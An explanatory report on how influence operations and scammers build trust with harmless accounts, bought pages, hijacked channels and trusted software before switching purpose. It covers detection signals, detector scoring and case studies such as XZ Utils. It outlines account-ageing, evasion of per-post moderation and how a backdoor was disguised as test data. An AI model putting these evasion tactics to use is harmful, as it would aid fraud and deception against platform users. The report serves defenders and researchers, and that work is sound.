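# Detecting accounts that build trust with harmless content before switching purpose

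## How the tactic works and why it is hard to catch

Some people who spread propaganda or commit fraud on social media first post harmless material, or nothing at all, until an account has followers, age and a clean record. They then use it for a different, concealed purpose. *Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025), a study of YouTube channels that take on new identities, describes a case from 2022. More than 22,000 people who had followed @InfoVacunatePy, a government-linked source of news about vaccination sites, found themselves following @HonorColoradoOk, an account affiliated with Paraguay's ruling party, after the original owners allegedly sold the account.

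The switch is the point at which the account's use changes. Researchers call this misleading repurposing when the operator (the person or group running the account) also changes the account's name and profile so that the public can no longer tell what it used to be. Scammers use the tactic, and so do influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them.

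### From acquisition to reuse

An operator first needs an account, and can create one, buy one or break into somebody else's. Sellers charge more for accounts that look more used. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) describes prices rising from bare accounts to ones with a profile picture and a few photographs.

Next the account has to grow, or at least get older. Some operators leave it idle. Others give an audience something it wants, and *Deception and the Strategy of Influence* (2020) describes the account as providing a legitimate service during this period. Operators can also grow an account mechanically. In *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter*, Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2023) compared 1,595 repurposed accounts with 1,385 that had changed their handle (the @name) for other reasons. Of the repurposed accounts, 81 had used #FF, a hashtag for trading follows, compared with 9 of the others.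 The researchers could search only 1% of all tweets, so the true numbers are probably higher.

To make the switch, the operator typically changes the name, handle and description together and often deletes old posts. Tweets disappeared in about a third of the repurposings that Elmas and colleagues examined, compared with 5% of the other handle changes. Many platforms let users make these changes without notifying followers. The operator can then exploit the audience, for example by posting propaganda or steering people to private chats to defraud them.

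Afterwards the operator deletes the account, or wipes it and uses it again. Reusing an account takes less work than building a new one, and wiping it destroys evidence. A researcher who records which accounts are pushing a false story may return months later to find harmless profiles with no trace of it.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, divides up a scam in much the same way. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) lists five steps: building infrastructure, preparing digital assets, engaging the target, executing the theft and cleaning up. The second step includes creating, ageing and compromising accounts. For malicious online operations in general, Meta uses a "kill chain", a model of the phases an operation passes through, which comes from Nimmo and Hutchins's *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (2023). Dividing an operation into steps helps defenders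 find the earliest one they can disrupt. Meta also sees scammers specialising, with some building accounts and others deploying them, so whoever ran the harmless phase may not know what the account is for.

### Five forms

How the operator came by the account, and what they did with it while they waited, decides where the evidence will be.

In the simplest case, an operator builds up an account and then switches its purpose. The same people run it on the same devices throughout, so login records may look normal, and an investigator has to look for a change in what the account posts or claims to be. But the operator may not need to change anything public. Meta describes innocuous pages that built an audience in Taiwan by posting the latest shopping deals. The scam link then went out by private message.

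When an operator buys an account, the handover tends to leave traces, such as a new device, a new language or an old description saying the account was for sale. The radio station WQCS (2023) reported on a Chinese operation that appeared to have bought Facebook pages from spam operators in Vietnam and Bangladesh. One page switched abruptly from lingerie ads in Chinese to English posts about riots in Kazakhstan.

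A hacked account also changes hands, but its rightful owner may notice and complain, and should get it back. Its activity in the months before the break-in won't look suspicious, because it was legitimate. Elmas and colleagues describe the Chilean musician Aisack, whose YouTube channel was taken over by hackers and disguised as an official Tesla channel to run a bitcoin scheme. In such cases, signs of the break-in itself, such as an unfamiliar login, matter more than the account's earlier conduct.

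Dormant accounts, which someone has created or acquired and then left almost inactive, have little earlier activity to compare with what they do later. Meta disabled more than 575,000 such accounts, most of them created in Pakistan, that it believes someone was storing for later scams. One clue was their names, in which a script had apparently combined Hindi characters in ways that a native speaker would be very unlikely to use. The best evidence for identifying dormant accounts often dates from registration.

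Finally, some operators never make a clear switch. They mix harmless and purposeful posts from the start, or introduce the purpose gradually. An Iranian network of about 300 accounts and pages, which Meta described in March 2026, put general news between its political posts so that its invented media brands would look like local grassroots ventures. The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026) quotes a Meta director, David Agranovich, as saying that such operations "often try to build credibility first". But when credibility-building and propaganda overlap, there is no switch date for a method that compares an account's earlier and later behavior to use. Elmas and colleagues found a similar pattern in 43 accounts from Russia, whose politically neutral personal profiles later acquired political slogans while the supposed person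 stayed the same. They called this "purpose overloading" and left it out of their definition of misleading repurposing, though they thought it stealthy and potentially malicious.

Real cases combine these forms. For example, one person may create a batch of accounts and leave them inactive for years, and another may buy them and start using them.

### What the operator gains

An established account is useful for its followers, and most of them stay after it changes purpose. In 2015, someone bought a Turkish account that had posted romantic quotes while posing as an attractive woman, and used it against an NGO during that year's elections. The account had about 40,000 followers when it was sold and still had 34,000 in 2022, according to Elmas and colleagues. Cuevas and colleagues tracked YouTube channels for twelve weeks after they were repurposed and found that subscriber numbers rose on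 average, often by a good deal. New subscribers could be masking some departures, but subscribers did not leave en masse. A bought audience is not always worth having, though, as many followers of the pages in the Kazakhstan case were themselves fake.

An account's age and clean enforcement record are less visible but perhaps as useful. Platforms commonly use an account's creation date, followers and engagement to judge how far to trust it and to hold back low-quality content. A new account that posts only spam or party slogans will therefore reach few people. An operator who takes over an older account inherits its standing and gets past the filter. Readers make a similar judgement when they take a large following as a sign that a source is worth hearing.

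Buying accounts from different sellers also helps an operator who runs many of them. The accounts have different histories and only recently began to coordinate, so an investigator looking for past coordination will find little.

Penalties seem rare, at least on YouTube. Among channels that Cuevas and colleagues found advertised for sale, about 85% were still up after 200 days, and the repurposed ones fared no worse than the rest. The researchers could not see whether YouTube had cut off any channel's advertising income, so they may have missed milder penalties.

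### Why single posts give so little away

Much automated moderation assesses one post at a time, using a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to estimate whether the post breaks a rule. During the trust-building stage, the account posts harmless content, such as cat videos or vaccination notices. The classifier is correct to pass these posts, so a better classifier would not help. While an account is dormant, there are no posts to assess.

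User reports do not solve the detection problem. Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated images to draw comments in Facebook groups. Its operators told the people who responded that they had won a prize, then asked them for a fee. Many users took the original posts for ordinary junk, so they may never have reported them.

These accounts can still be hard to catch after the switch. A political opinion doesn't break a rule just because the person posting it lies about who they are, so Meta focuses on the deception rather than the content when it acts against "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (its term for networks of accounts that work together and use false identities to mislead people). Many switches are also harmless. Cuevas and colleagues found 1,024 repurposed channels through the marketplace, and 53% of them later carried content on sensitive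 subjects such as politics, news or cryptocurrency. They detected no such content on the other 479, one of which changed from a sports page to a musician's page.

So the evidence has to come from comparison, and there are two comparisons to make.

A behavioural-shift signal is a measured difference between what an account did before and what it does now, such as a new language, a new subject, a mass deletion or a burst of activity after a long silence. Measuring it requires a record of the account's earlier state, which the operator may have erased. Detection also has to allow for the many honest people who change how they use their accounts. In the Twitter archive that Elmas and colleagues used, 59 million of 446 million accounts had changed their handle at some point. Innocent reasons included marriage, rebranding and teenagers becoming fans of a new pop star.

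The other method compares accounts with each other. A coordination signal is a similarity in timing, content, profile changes or infrastructure that independent users would rarely show. In the prize scam, operators put coded strings in their posts, probably to track their campaigns, and ran a very large number of accounts from a small number of devices. These signals can appear before any switch, and they are the main hope for detecting dormant accounts and operations that mix their content from the start. They don't help detect an account working alone, and relying on them can falsely flag fans and campaigners, who also coordinate openly.

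### How to score a detector

Whichever signals a detector uses, the same few numbers describe how well it works. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a platform examines 1,000 accounts, of which 20 have made a concealed switch. The detector produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Switched accounts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Innocent accounts | 49 | 931 | 980 |
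| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of examined accounts that switched purpose, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of switched accounts that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that had switched, here only 16 of 65, or about 25%, so about three in four flagged accounts are innocent.

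F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either of them is low. This detector's F1 is about 0.38. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because this detector classifies 94.7% of accounts correctly, while one that never flagged any account would classify 98% correctly.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, and

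precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same detector's precision rises from 25% to 94% when half the accounts in the test sample have switched, and falls to about 4% when only 0.25% have. The 0.25% rate is realistic. Cuevas and colleagues estimate that roughly 0.25% of the YouTube channels in the population they sampled took on a new identity between January and March 2025, and not all of those channels did so for a harmful purpose.

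For the same reason, a good score on a research dataset may be a poor guide to performance on a live platform. One version of the detector that Elmas and colleagues built reached 92% precision and 93% recall on popular Twitter accounts, but wrongly flagged 37% of the innocent ones. Precision was high despite these errors because repurposed accounts far outnumbered innocent accounts in the test sample. The innocent accounts were also hard cases, because an earlier version of the detector had already picked them out for drastic changes of name and description. The 37% rate is therefore not the one to expect among ordinary users.

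Narrowing the pool before the detector runs can raise the base rate. Cuevas and colleagues started with about 1.4 million channels and kept only the 10,200 that had changed their handle, about a third of which had been repurposed. A language model then sorted these with a false positive rate of 4.9%, which at that base rate gives a precision of roughly 90%. Applied to all 1.4 million channels, the same false positive rate would have produced more than 60,000 false alarms. However, the filter excludes any channel that changed everything except its handle.

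## Influence operations that built audiences first

Most of the early political cases come from Twitter, which published data on accounts it had linked to governments. Twitter also gave each account a permanent number, so researchers could follow an account even when its name changed. The recent cases come mainly from Facebook and Instagram.

### Twitter cases, 2015 to 2020

The clearest early example is a Turkish Twitter account that someone bought and used in 2015 against Vote and Beyond, an NGO with more than 60,000 election observers. Sozeri, a volunteer for the NGO, exposed the account in *How pro-government trolls are using a sexy Twitter bot*. It was named "Vote and Fraud" and had 42,000 followers but only one tweet. Its permanent ID number matched a profile that had been tweeting romantic quotes a week earlier. It had gained its followers through an app that automated follow-backs,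 and it was following 41,000 accounts itself. A seller had offered it on a webmasters' forum for 200 lira, about $70. The new owner used it to post anonymous "voter testimonies" accusing opposition parties of coercing people.

The same seller had traded at least 70 other accounts. Sozeri also found an account with 182,000 followers that was posting relationship jokes a month before it began attacking the HDP, an opposition party. The Daily Dot, which published these findings, reported on two accounts that had tweeted sexist jokes before they were sold and renamed. The jokes had attracted young men, a suitable audience for the nationalist messages that followed, though most of the followers were bots.

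A better-known case involves the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation in St Petersburg that ran fake accounts to influence politics abroad. *Disinformation Warfare* (Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, 2018) traced one of these accounts through a 1% sample of tweets. In May 2016 it was called Pen_Air and its profile read "National American news". On 8 September, two months before the US presidential election, it became Blacks4DTrump, supposedly run by African-American supporters of Donald Trump. Over the next eleven months it grew from about 1,200 followers to nearly 9,000. Then, around 18 August 2017, the operator deleted almost all its tweets and renamed it southlonestar2, a "Proud American and TEXAN patriot" hostile to Islam.

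This is a weaker example of the tactic than the three names suggest. Pen_Air was already attacking Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton while it posed as a news outlet, so its operators changed the persona far more than the message. Most of its followers also arrived after the first switch. In 2017 the operators reused an audience of Trump supporters, and a Texan patriot persona suited that audience well.

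Some IRA accounts started out harmless. Dawson and Innes, in *How Russia's Internet Research Agency Built its Disinformation Campaign*, call the pattern "narrative switching". Operators wrote about everyday subjects that suited the persona and turned to politics later, often much later. Even then, only about a fifth of a typical account's output was openly political.

Some operators switched from one political side to the other. Eleven German-language accounts sent hundreds of tweets supporting Angela Merkel in July and August 2016, and all stopped on 12 August. They were silent for at least six months, then returned and posted in support of the far-right AfD around the federal election of September 2017. One account's operator deleted 80% of its tweets during the break. That account had eight followers before the silence and 75 after it, so it had built almost no audience before switching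 sides.

*Engaging with others*, a study of the IRA's English-language accounts from 2015 to 2017, divides their activity into three phases with different functions. New accounts first replied to prominent users in the circles they wanted to join. For most of the following year, they posted a roughly even mix of their own material and retweets of outsiders, and their average follower counts grew. In September and October 2016, the accounts posing as right-wing and left-wing Americans increased their retweets of outsiders to more than 90% of their output. Most of the people they retweeted had small followings and politics that matched the persona. A third set of accounts, which joined in hashtag games, also gained followers but never made this shift to retweeting, and went quiet in 2017.

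In May 2020 an account called @QtrGov, which claimed to represent a Qatari government in exile, spread a rumour of a coup in Qatar. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Royal Sockpuppets and Handle Switching* places it in a network of 33 accounts that Twitter linked to the Saudi government. The network's tweets went back to 2010. Some accounts had used tools to tweet Quran verses automatically, and from late 2018 several appeared to have changed their names and deleted their old tweets. One, using the name of a Qatari royal living in Saudi Arabia, had more than a million followers.

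The Stanford investigators could not see the accounts' old names, so they had to infer that the accounts had been repurposed. Elmas and colleagues later used archived tweets to confirm this for @QtrGov. Before the switch, that account had shared only Islamic quotes, promised to follow back anyone who followed it, and gained about 90,000 followers.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Meta's August 2026 report describes two networks whose operators clearly prepared their pages before using them for politics. The larger one ran from France and Spain and targeted France and seven African countries. Meta traced it to freelancers who were probably working for Russians. The operators first bought patriotic but nonpolitical advertisements, which attracted real followers and avoided Meta's rules on political advertising. They then showed those followers political posts without paying to promote them. These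 posts stirred up hostility to Ukraine in France and promoted military cooperation between Moscow and the Sahel.

About 184,200 accounts followed the network's 24 pages. The operators spent around $21,400 on advertising, or about 12 cents per follower if every follower came through an ad. A patriotic local page can start posting about politics without changing its name, so the switch may not be visible in its profile.

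The other network ran from Russia and prepared pages for Hungary's 2026 election. Its operators created some of them months in advance and posted legitimate news on them to make them look authentic. Just before the campaign, they reactivated the dormant pages and renamed them all at the same time. The pages then posed as Hungarian and Ukrainian media and pushed fabricated stories against the opposition Tisza party. The network was small, with four pages, about 15,200 followers and $1,400 of advertising, and Meta removed it before the vote. Meta gives only one follower count, so it's unclear how many followers came from the harmless news and how many from the later advertisements.

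A much larger Romanian network is harder to classify. DFRLab's *An inauthentic network of Facebook assets links to fringe news outlets* (2026), a brief from a disinformation research group, covers 45 Facebook pages with 17.5 million followers between them (anyone who follows two pages counts twice). Pages such as *In Familie* and *Acasa in Romania* ("At Home in Romania") posted nostalgia, religion, horoscopes and celebrity gossip. The network also posted alarming headlines about war and the collapse of the government, with links to fringe news sites.

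In the 63,917 posts that DFRLab analysed, from June 2025 to March 2026, the network mixed the two kinds of content and did not switch from one to the other. It may have switched earlier, because the Romanian outlet G4Media reported that many of the accounts "suddenly turn into pages of political propaganda" before the presidential election of May 2025. DFRLab's data start a month too late to test this. The linked sites carried advertisements from a Russia-linked company, and DFRLab lists both advertising revenue and political influence as possible aims of the network.

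A new feature on X (formerly Twitter) exposed many false identities but few accounts that had switched purpose. Since November 2025, each profile has shown the country or region from which the account seems to operate and how many times its username has changed. Fortune (2025) reported that MAGA NATION, an account with more than 400,000 followers and "America First" in its profile, appeared to be in Eastern Europe. X's head of product admitted that the data were "not 100%". An account that has lied about its location from the start hasn't switched purpose, and its owner may not care about politics. One possible motive, according to Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025), is X's programme for sharing revenue with large creators.

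*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,200 accounts that claimed to be in the United States and mentioned its politics in their profiles. X's data contradicted the claimed location for half of them, though some of their owners may have moved abroad. The mismatched accounts were more likely to have changed their usernames, which would fit repurposing. But they leaned no further left or right than the others, and they posted more about scams and cryptocurrency. The researchers concluded that these accounts looked at least as much like cross-border fraud as foreign political influence.

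### How common the tactic is

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often influence operations build an audience with harmless content before switching purpose. Of the nine shorter case summaries in Meta's August report, only the French-Spanish and Hungarian ones plainly describe a harmless phase followed by a switch, though an Iranian network posing as Americans may fit too. Each summary is only a few paragraphs long, and Meta may have left the early history out of others.

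Some operations don't build an audience. Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation that Meta tracks, floods platforms with crude advertisements and keeps replacing the fake websites behind them. It relies on volume, so it has little need for trusted accounts, but Meta usually blocks the advertisements before anyone sees them. Doppelganger targeted Hungary in 2026, as did another Russian network that used carefully aged pages.

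Elmas and colleagues found archived tweets for 38,426 accounts that Twitter had tied to state-backed operations in its data releases. Of these, 8,370 (22%) had changed their handle at some point, compared with 13% of all users in the archive. The researchers labelled 1,676 of the changes by hand and judged only 512 of them, about 31%, to be misleading repurposing. If that share held throughout, roughly 7% of the state-linked accounts would have been repurposed in this way. The labelled cases were not a random sample, so this is only a rough guess.

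Zannettou and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Only 9% of the Russian accounts had changed their handle, compared with 19% of ordinary users. But their sample held about 27 tweets for each Russian account and 96 for each ordinary one, so they had fewer chances to see a Russian account under two names. Counts of handle changes also miss any operator who keeps the same handle but starts posting about something else.

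Accounts seem to build audiences much more often than they switch purpose. Dawson and Innes checked 69 IRA accounts and found that 41 had followed and unfollowed people in bulk to attract followers in return, while 13 had bought followers. All 17 of the already notorious accounts in the sample had used the first method, so the share among ordinary IRA accounts was probably lower.

### How many people the accounts reached

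Follower counts exaggerate an operation's reach. @QtrGov had 90,000 followers, but its coup rumour drew about 2,300 interactions. An academic, Marc Owen Jones, soon exposed the network. The Romanian pages average about 390,000 followers, but their posts average only 21 likes, shares and comments combined, based on DFRLab's totals.

The best evidence on what people saw comes from Stanford researchers who had access to Meta's records. According to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Is that political post real—or a money-making scam?*, at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15% of the platform's active adult users, saw content from 49 deceptive networks during the 2020 US elections. Three of those networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached, and a network needed ordinary users to reshare its posts to spread widely. These figures suggest that most attempts to win a large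 audience fail, but they cover deceptive networks of every kind, so they don't show that a harmless first phase helps.

Two-thirds of the 49 networks sought money and used politics to attract an audience. Newer networks do the same. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) describes a commercial operation in Sri Lanka that spread anti-migrant messages aimed at the United Kingdom through 128 Facebook pages and groups with more than 1.6 million followers. A lifestyle page that turns political does not necessarily have a government behind it.

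Reaching people is also different from influencing them. Zannettou and colleagues modelled how links spread between groups of users and estimated that the Russian accounts prompted about 0.01% of other Twitter users' posts containing the same links. The accounts had more success with links to RT, a Russian state news outlet. The model doesn't measure whether anybody changed their mind, and the IRA may have cared more about provoking arguments than about spreading links.

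### Whether followers stayed

The Turkish account provides the only long-term retention figure among these cases. In 2022 it still had more than four-fifths as many followers as when it was sold. This is a net count, so new followers may have replaced some who left. Many of the original followers also came through an automated follow-back app, and bots or people who never chose the account have little reason to unfollow it when it changes. The figure may therefore reflect neglected follower accounts more than loyal readers.

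We have no follower counts from both before and after the switch for @QtrGov or the two networks that Meta removed. Pen_Air gained followers after its first name change, but it started with so few that the growth hides any losses. The YouTube study described earlier, in which subscriber numbers rose on average over twelve weeks, is stronger evidence, although most of those channels were unrelated to influence operations.

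X's location feature offers an indirect test, because it showed audiences that some accounts had misled them. Chuai and colleagues compared the seven weeks before the feature was introduced with the fourteen weeks after. Accounts whose claimed locations were contradicted posted 13.1% less than they would have if they had followed the other accounts' trend. Reposts and replies per post did not measurably change. X shows the location on the profile page, not beside each post, so many readers probably never saw it. Readers who miss a false location that X exposes may well also miss a change of purpose that nobody points out.

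### The selection problem

All of this evidence comes from operations that somebody caught, and some kinds are easier to catch than others. Sozeri noticed an account with 42,000 followers and one tweet. If its buyer had kept the old posts and introduced politics over several months, there would have been little to notice. @QtrGov drew attention by impersonating a government. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent abrupt and careless switches, and a detector that does well on them may do worse on patient operators.

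Which accounts appear in a platform's data releases also depends on how the platform searched for them. Twitter never published the criteria it used to identify Russian accounts, and it announced more than 1,000 additional ones six days before Zannettou and colleagues finished writing. If a platform searches for groups of accounts that act together, its releases will contain few operators who work alone.

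Accounts still in their harmless phase are missing from the record because they look like ordinary accounts. When a platform removes one early, it may log the account as fake without ever learning its purpose. Both gaps lead to undercounting of these accounts. The record probably overstates their typical reach, since an account with a million followers is more likely to make the news than one with 75.

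Removing an account also makes it impossible to see whether its followers would have stayed, and operators may abandon accounts whose followers have left. The Turkish account is unusual because it was still online seven years later, so its follower retention could be measured.

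## Scams, account sales and trusted software that turned harmful

A scammer's purpose is easier to establish than a propagandist's because someone eventually asks for money. By then, the conversation may have moved to another service, and the person asking may not be the one who built the account.

### Where trust-building falls in a scam

Meta calls its five-step model of a scam the Fraud Attack Chain. Meta's December 2025 report also sets out who can see what at each stage:

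| Stage | What the scammers do | Who can see it best |
|---|---|---|
| Build infrastructure | Obtain premises, computers, SIM cards and web hosting | Police, phone companies, hosting firms |
| Prepare digital assets | Create, buy, age or hijack accounts and websites | Online platforms |
| Engage | Contact people and win their confidence | Online platforms, until the conversation moves elsewhere |
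| Execute | Take money or information | Banks and payment firms |
| Clean up | Move the money, block victims, recycle equipment | Hardly anyone |

Scammers build trust at two of these stages. While preparing digital assets, they make an account look credible to anyone who comes across it, and while engaging, they win over a particular person. Some scams depend almost entirely on one kind of trust-building, and the two kinds leave different evidence.

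Meta recommends acting early, since each stage builds on the last and victims usually lose their money late. But the evidence is weakest early on, because scammers imitate ordinary users when they make contact. Meta acknowledges that defenders may then lack the confidence to act. The company has an interest in a model that gives banks and phone companies a share of the work, though Meta can't see bank transfers itself.

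### Engagement bait and shopping deals

The fake-prize network described earlier, with more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and pages, targeted people mostly in the United States for gift-card fraud. Besides AI-generated images, its operators posted celebrity bait and emotional religious or political material, mainly in large public groups. They moved the "winners" off Facebook, asked for personal details and told them to buy gift cards.

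These accounts had little need for followers of their own, because the groups already had an audience and the bait showed which members would respond to a stranger. Meta places this step between preparing assets and engaging. A detector looking for accounts that gain followers and then change subject could miss the whole network, because an account can keep posting the same kind of picture while the fraud happens elsewhere.

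Meta also removed a network that used AI-generated religious images to find receptive people, then apparently asked them for "donations" in chat groups and on websites. Meta doesn't report how many people lost money to either network, so the figure of half a million accounts indicates how easily the operators could create them but is a poor guide to the harm.

The Taiwanese deal pages built their own followings. Their operators later sent links privately to websites that imitated the parcel services of well-known convenience stores, and used these sites to defraud both buyers and sellers.

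Meta blocked more than 10,000 of the imitation domains. As it blocked old ones, the operators registered slightly altered versions of the same names, a technique known as typosquatting. This suits scammers because the page, which takes time to build, stays innocuous, and the blocked domains are cheap to replace.

### YouTube channels disguised as Tesla

Scammers can get an audience faster by hijacking established accounts than by building their own. In June 2022, BBC News' *YouTube accused of not tackling Musk Bitcoin scam streams* reported that hackers were renaming dozens of YouTube channels every few days to look like official Tesla channels. They probably gained access by buying leaked passwords or guessing common ones. The hackers then livestreamed footage of Elon Musk, mostly from a genuine panel discussion, and promised to double any cryptocurrency viewers sent.

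Tens of thousands of people watched these streams over four days. The scammers' wallets received $243,000 in just over a week, from 41 transfers averaging about $5,900 each. The scheme could therefore pay well even if almost every viewer recognized the scam.

By 2024, the footage could also be fake. DFRLab's *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* (2024) describes the takeover of @ChampsNetworkHD, a channel that normally posted gaming videos. During the stream, the channel was called "Tesla", had the handle @Tesla_Event_Live24 and showed none of its old videos. A QR code sent viewers to their phones, away from YouTube's moderators and any scam protection on their computers.

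The security company Bitdefender thinks hijackers automate this makeover, because doing it by hand would give the owner time to notice. Bitdefender's *A Deep Dive into Stream-Jacking Attacks on YouTube* also found that hijackers mistakenly left some channels with their old name or handle, which YouTube lets users change only twice in two weeks.

Hijackers gain access to a channel's subscribers more than they gain the subscribers' trust. Someone who subscribed for gaming videos has no particular reason to trust the channel about bitcoin, so the scam also relies on Tesla's credibility.

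Sold channels change more slowly. Cuevas and colleagues studied channels that were repurposed after being listed on Fameswap, a large account marketplace. The median time from listing to a new name, handle and description was 30 days. About 12% of these channels carried cryptocurrency content, compared with 1.4% of a group that had not been repurposed. The researchers worked from titles and descriptions and did not judge whether individual videos were fraudulent.

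### The market for accounts

In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues studied the trade between account builders and their customers by buying 121,027 accounts from 27 sellers, with Twitter's permission, between June 2012 and April 2013. The median price was four cents, and sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day.

These sellers mostly offered working logins with no audience. But they often registered accounts months ahead, and some advertised "pre-aged" accounts with unique biographies. Age was worth paying for because Twitter would disable a new account on weak signs of misbehaviour but waited for much stronger evidence against an old one, to avoid hurting legitimate users.

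In the months they were active, the 27 sellers were responsible for an estimated 10–20% of all new accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam. They earned between $127,000 and $459,000 from selling accounts.

The sellers also cheated their customers. One tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times. Somebody logged back in to 10% of the accounts after the researchers had bought them, typically within three days, and 6% showed signs of having a second buyer. A sold account's login history may therefore show several overlapping owners rather than a single handover.

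Mazza, Cola and Tesconi (2022), in *Ready-to-(ab)use*, studied what happened to accounts after they went on sale. They found more than 60,000 fake Twitter accounts on an underground market between June 2019 and July 2021 and tracked changes to their profiles. Fewer than 40% tweeted in 2020. Among those that did, the researchers identified four coordinated campaigns, which included an attempt to influence politics in Buenos Aires, cryptocurrency scams and advertising for counterfeit goods.

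Much of the trade in social media accounts now happens on public marketplaces. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 of them between February and June 2024. It found only 65 relevant posts on six dark-web markets. The median asking price was $17 for an account on X, $298 on Instagram and about $755 on TikTok and YouTube.

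A new account costs far less. Platforms usually send a code to a phone number before they open one, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell access to those codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average cost of passing this check at about 10 cents on X and Instagram in the year to July 2025. The gap between 10 cents and $298 is only a rough guide to what sellers think followers and history are worth, because not every purchased code works. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

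The supply of such codes can be very large. In October 2025, police in several European countries seized about 1,200 devices for running SIM cards in bulk and 40,000 cards. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* reports that the service was linked to more than 49 million accounts. Some manufacturers may also keep their own stock, as Meta suspects whoever created the 575,000 dormant accounts did.

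Estimates of the market's total value are doubtful. The accounts that Beluri and colleagues found had a combined asking price of $64 million, but 345 listings above $20,000 made up 59% of that. Cuevas and colleagues later counted 25,404 listings on Fameswap alone, with a combined asking price of $367 million. They found only $1.16 million in sales with a disclosed price, averaging $731 each. Many deals happen privately, so the true sales figure is higher by an unknown amount. The growth in listings is better established, since an earlier study found only 3,112 on Fameswap between 2019 and 2021.

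It is also hard to tell how many of these accounts scammers use. Beluri and colleagues could inspect 11,457 of the accounts on offer and concluded that about a third had posted scams. However, they grouped similar posts by computer and judged each group from a sample of 25, so harmless posts could end up in a group labelled as a scam. Their scam categories also included requests for likes and motivational greetings. The seller may have written the posts on an account that is for sale, so these figures don't show what buyers did.

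### Trust built one person at a time

In romance scams and long-running investment scams, scammers build trust mostly through conversation, befriending or courting someone before asking for money or recommending an investment. According to Meta, scammers make first contact on one service, then quickly try to move the target to a messaging app, where they can keep building rapport.

This leaves few of the public signals that a repurposed account produces. The scammer doesn't need followers, and the profile doesn't have to change, because the same invented person befriends the victim and asks for the money. The switch happens in a private message, often on a service the original platform cannot monitor.

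A scammer can also keep a target's trust more easily after losing an account. If the target has already moved to a messaging app, the scammer can continue the conversation there, whereas an operator who loses a page with 100,000 followers loses access to most of them at once.

Meta faced this problem with a network of more than 2,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts, run mainly from Ghana and Nigeria, that targeted the West African diaspora. The operators promoted fake investment platforms, a fake cryptocurrency and other schemes, and steered people to outside websites and private chats. Most of their activity on Meta's own services was preparation, so the company had little direct fraud to find.

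Platforms can ask the target to help detect a scam. In late 2025 Meta was testing a Messenger feature that warns people when a new contact sends a suspicious message and offers an AI review of the recent chat. The review can work only if the person agrees to it and the conversation is still on Messenger. Someone who already trusts the scammer may see no reason to agree.

Platforms can still look for links between the accounts that make first contact. Meta says it disrupted nearly 12 million accounts associated with criminal scam centres in the first half of 2025. That shows scam centres need many accounts, but not how many long conversations Meta interrupted.

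### Software that turned harmful

Operators also use this tactic with software, by gaining permission to publish updates to a program that people already use. A malicious update may then install itself, whereas an account that switches purpose still has to persuade its followers.

The best-known case is XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Russ Cox, a software engineer, reconstructed the events in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, then continued to contribute, and much of the work was useful. The project depended on one overstretched volunteer, Lasse Collin. In 2022 other accounts with little or no history elsewhere began complaining about slow progress and pressing him to share control. By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing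 official releases.

In February 2024, more than two years after the first contribution, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. On affected computers, it would have let anyone with the right secret key run commands through SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a server remotely. Jia Tan disguised the malicious code as test data. The script that activated it was in the downloadable package but not in the public repository, where other developers would normally look for changes.

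Browser extensions (small programs that add features to a browser) offer an easier route, because a buyer can acquire the users along with the code. The Great Suspender, which saved memory by putting unused Chrome tabs to sleep, had about two million users when its developer handed it to an unidentified buyer in June 2020. That October, the new owner released an update that could run code from an outside server. Chrome updates extensions automatically, so existing users received it without doing anything. Google removed the extension in February 2021.

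The security company Koi describes an even longer wait in *4.3 Million Browsers Infected* (2025). Several browser extensions, some from 2018 and 2019, worked normally for years, and Google marked some as featured or verified. In mid-2024, when they had about 300,000 users, an update made them check every hour for new instructions and run whatever code came back. Reviewing an extension only when it enters the store cannot catch a change its publisher makes five years later.

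### What exposed each case

| Case | What gave it away | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Gift-card network | Coded strings in posts, and a few devices running a great many accounts | Meta |
| Taiwanese deal pages | New web domains resembling a known brand | Meta, using registration data and tips from partners |
| Hijacked YouTube channels | A sudden change of name and content | Followers, owners and journalists |
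| West African investment network | Email addresses already linked to fraud | An American centre that gathers intelligence on fraud against older people |
| XZ Utils | Remote logins that took half a second too long | A software engineer |
| The Great Suspender | An update with no matching public source code | Users |

Among the scams, only the hijacked channels were exposed by a public change of identity. Aisack, the musician mentioned earlier, learned that something was wrong when followers on other networks asked why his channel was streaming Tesla content. Such questions don't help after a sale, because the previous owner has no reason to complain.

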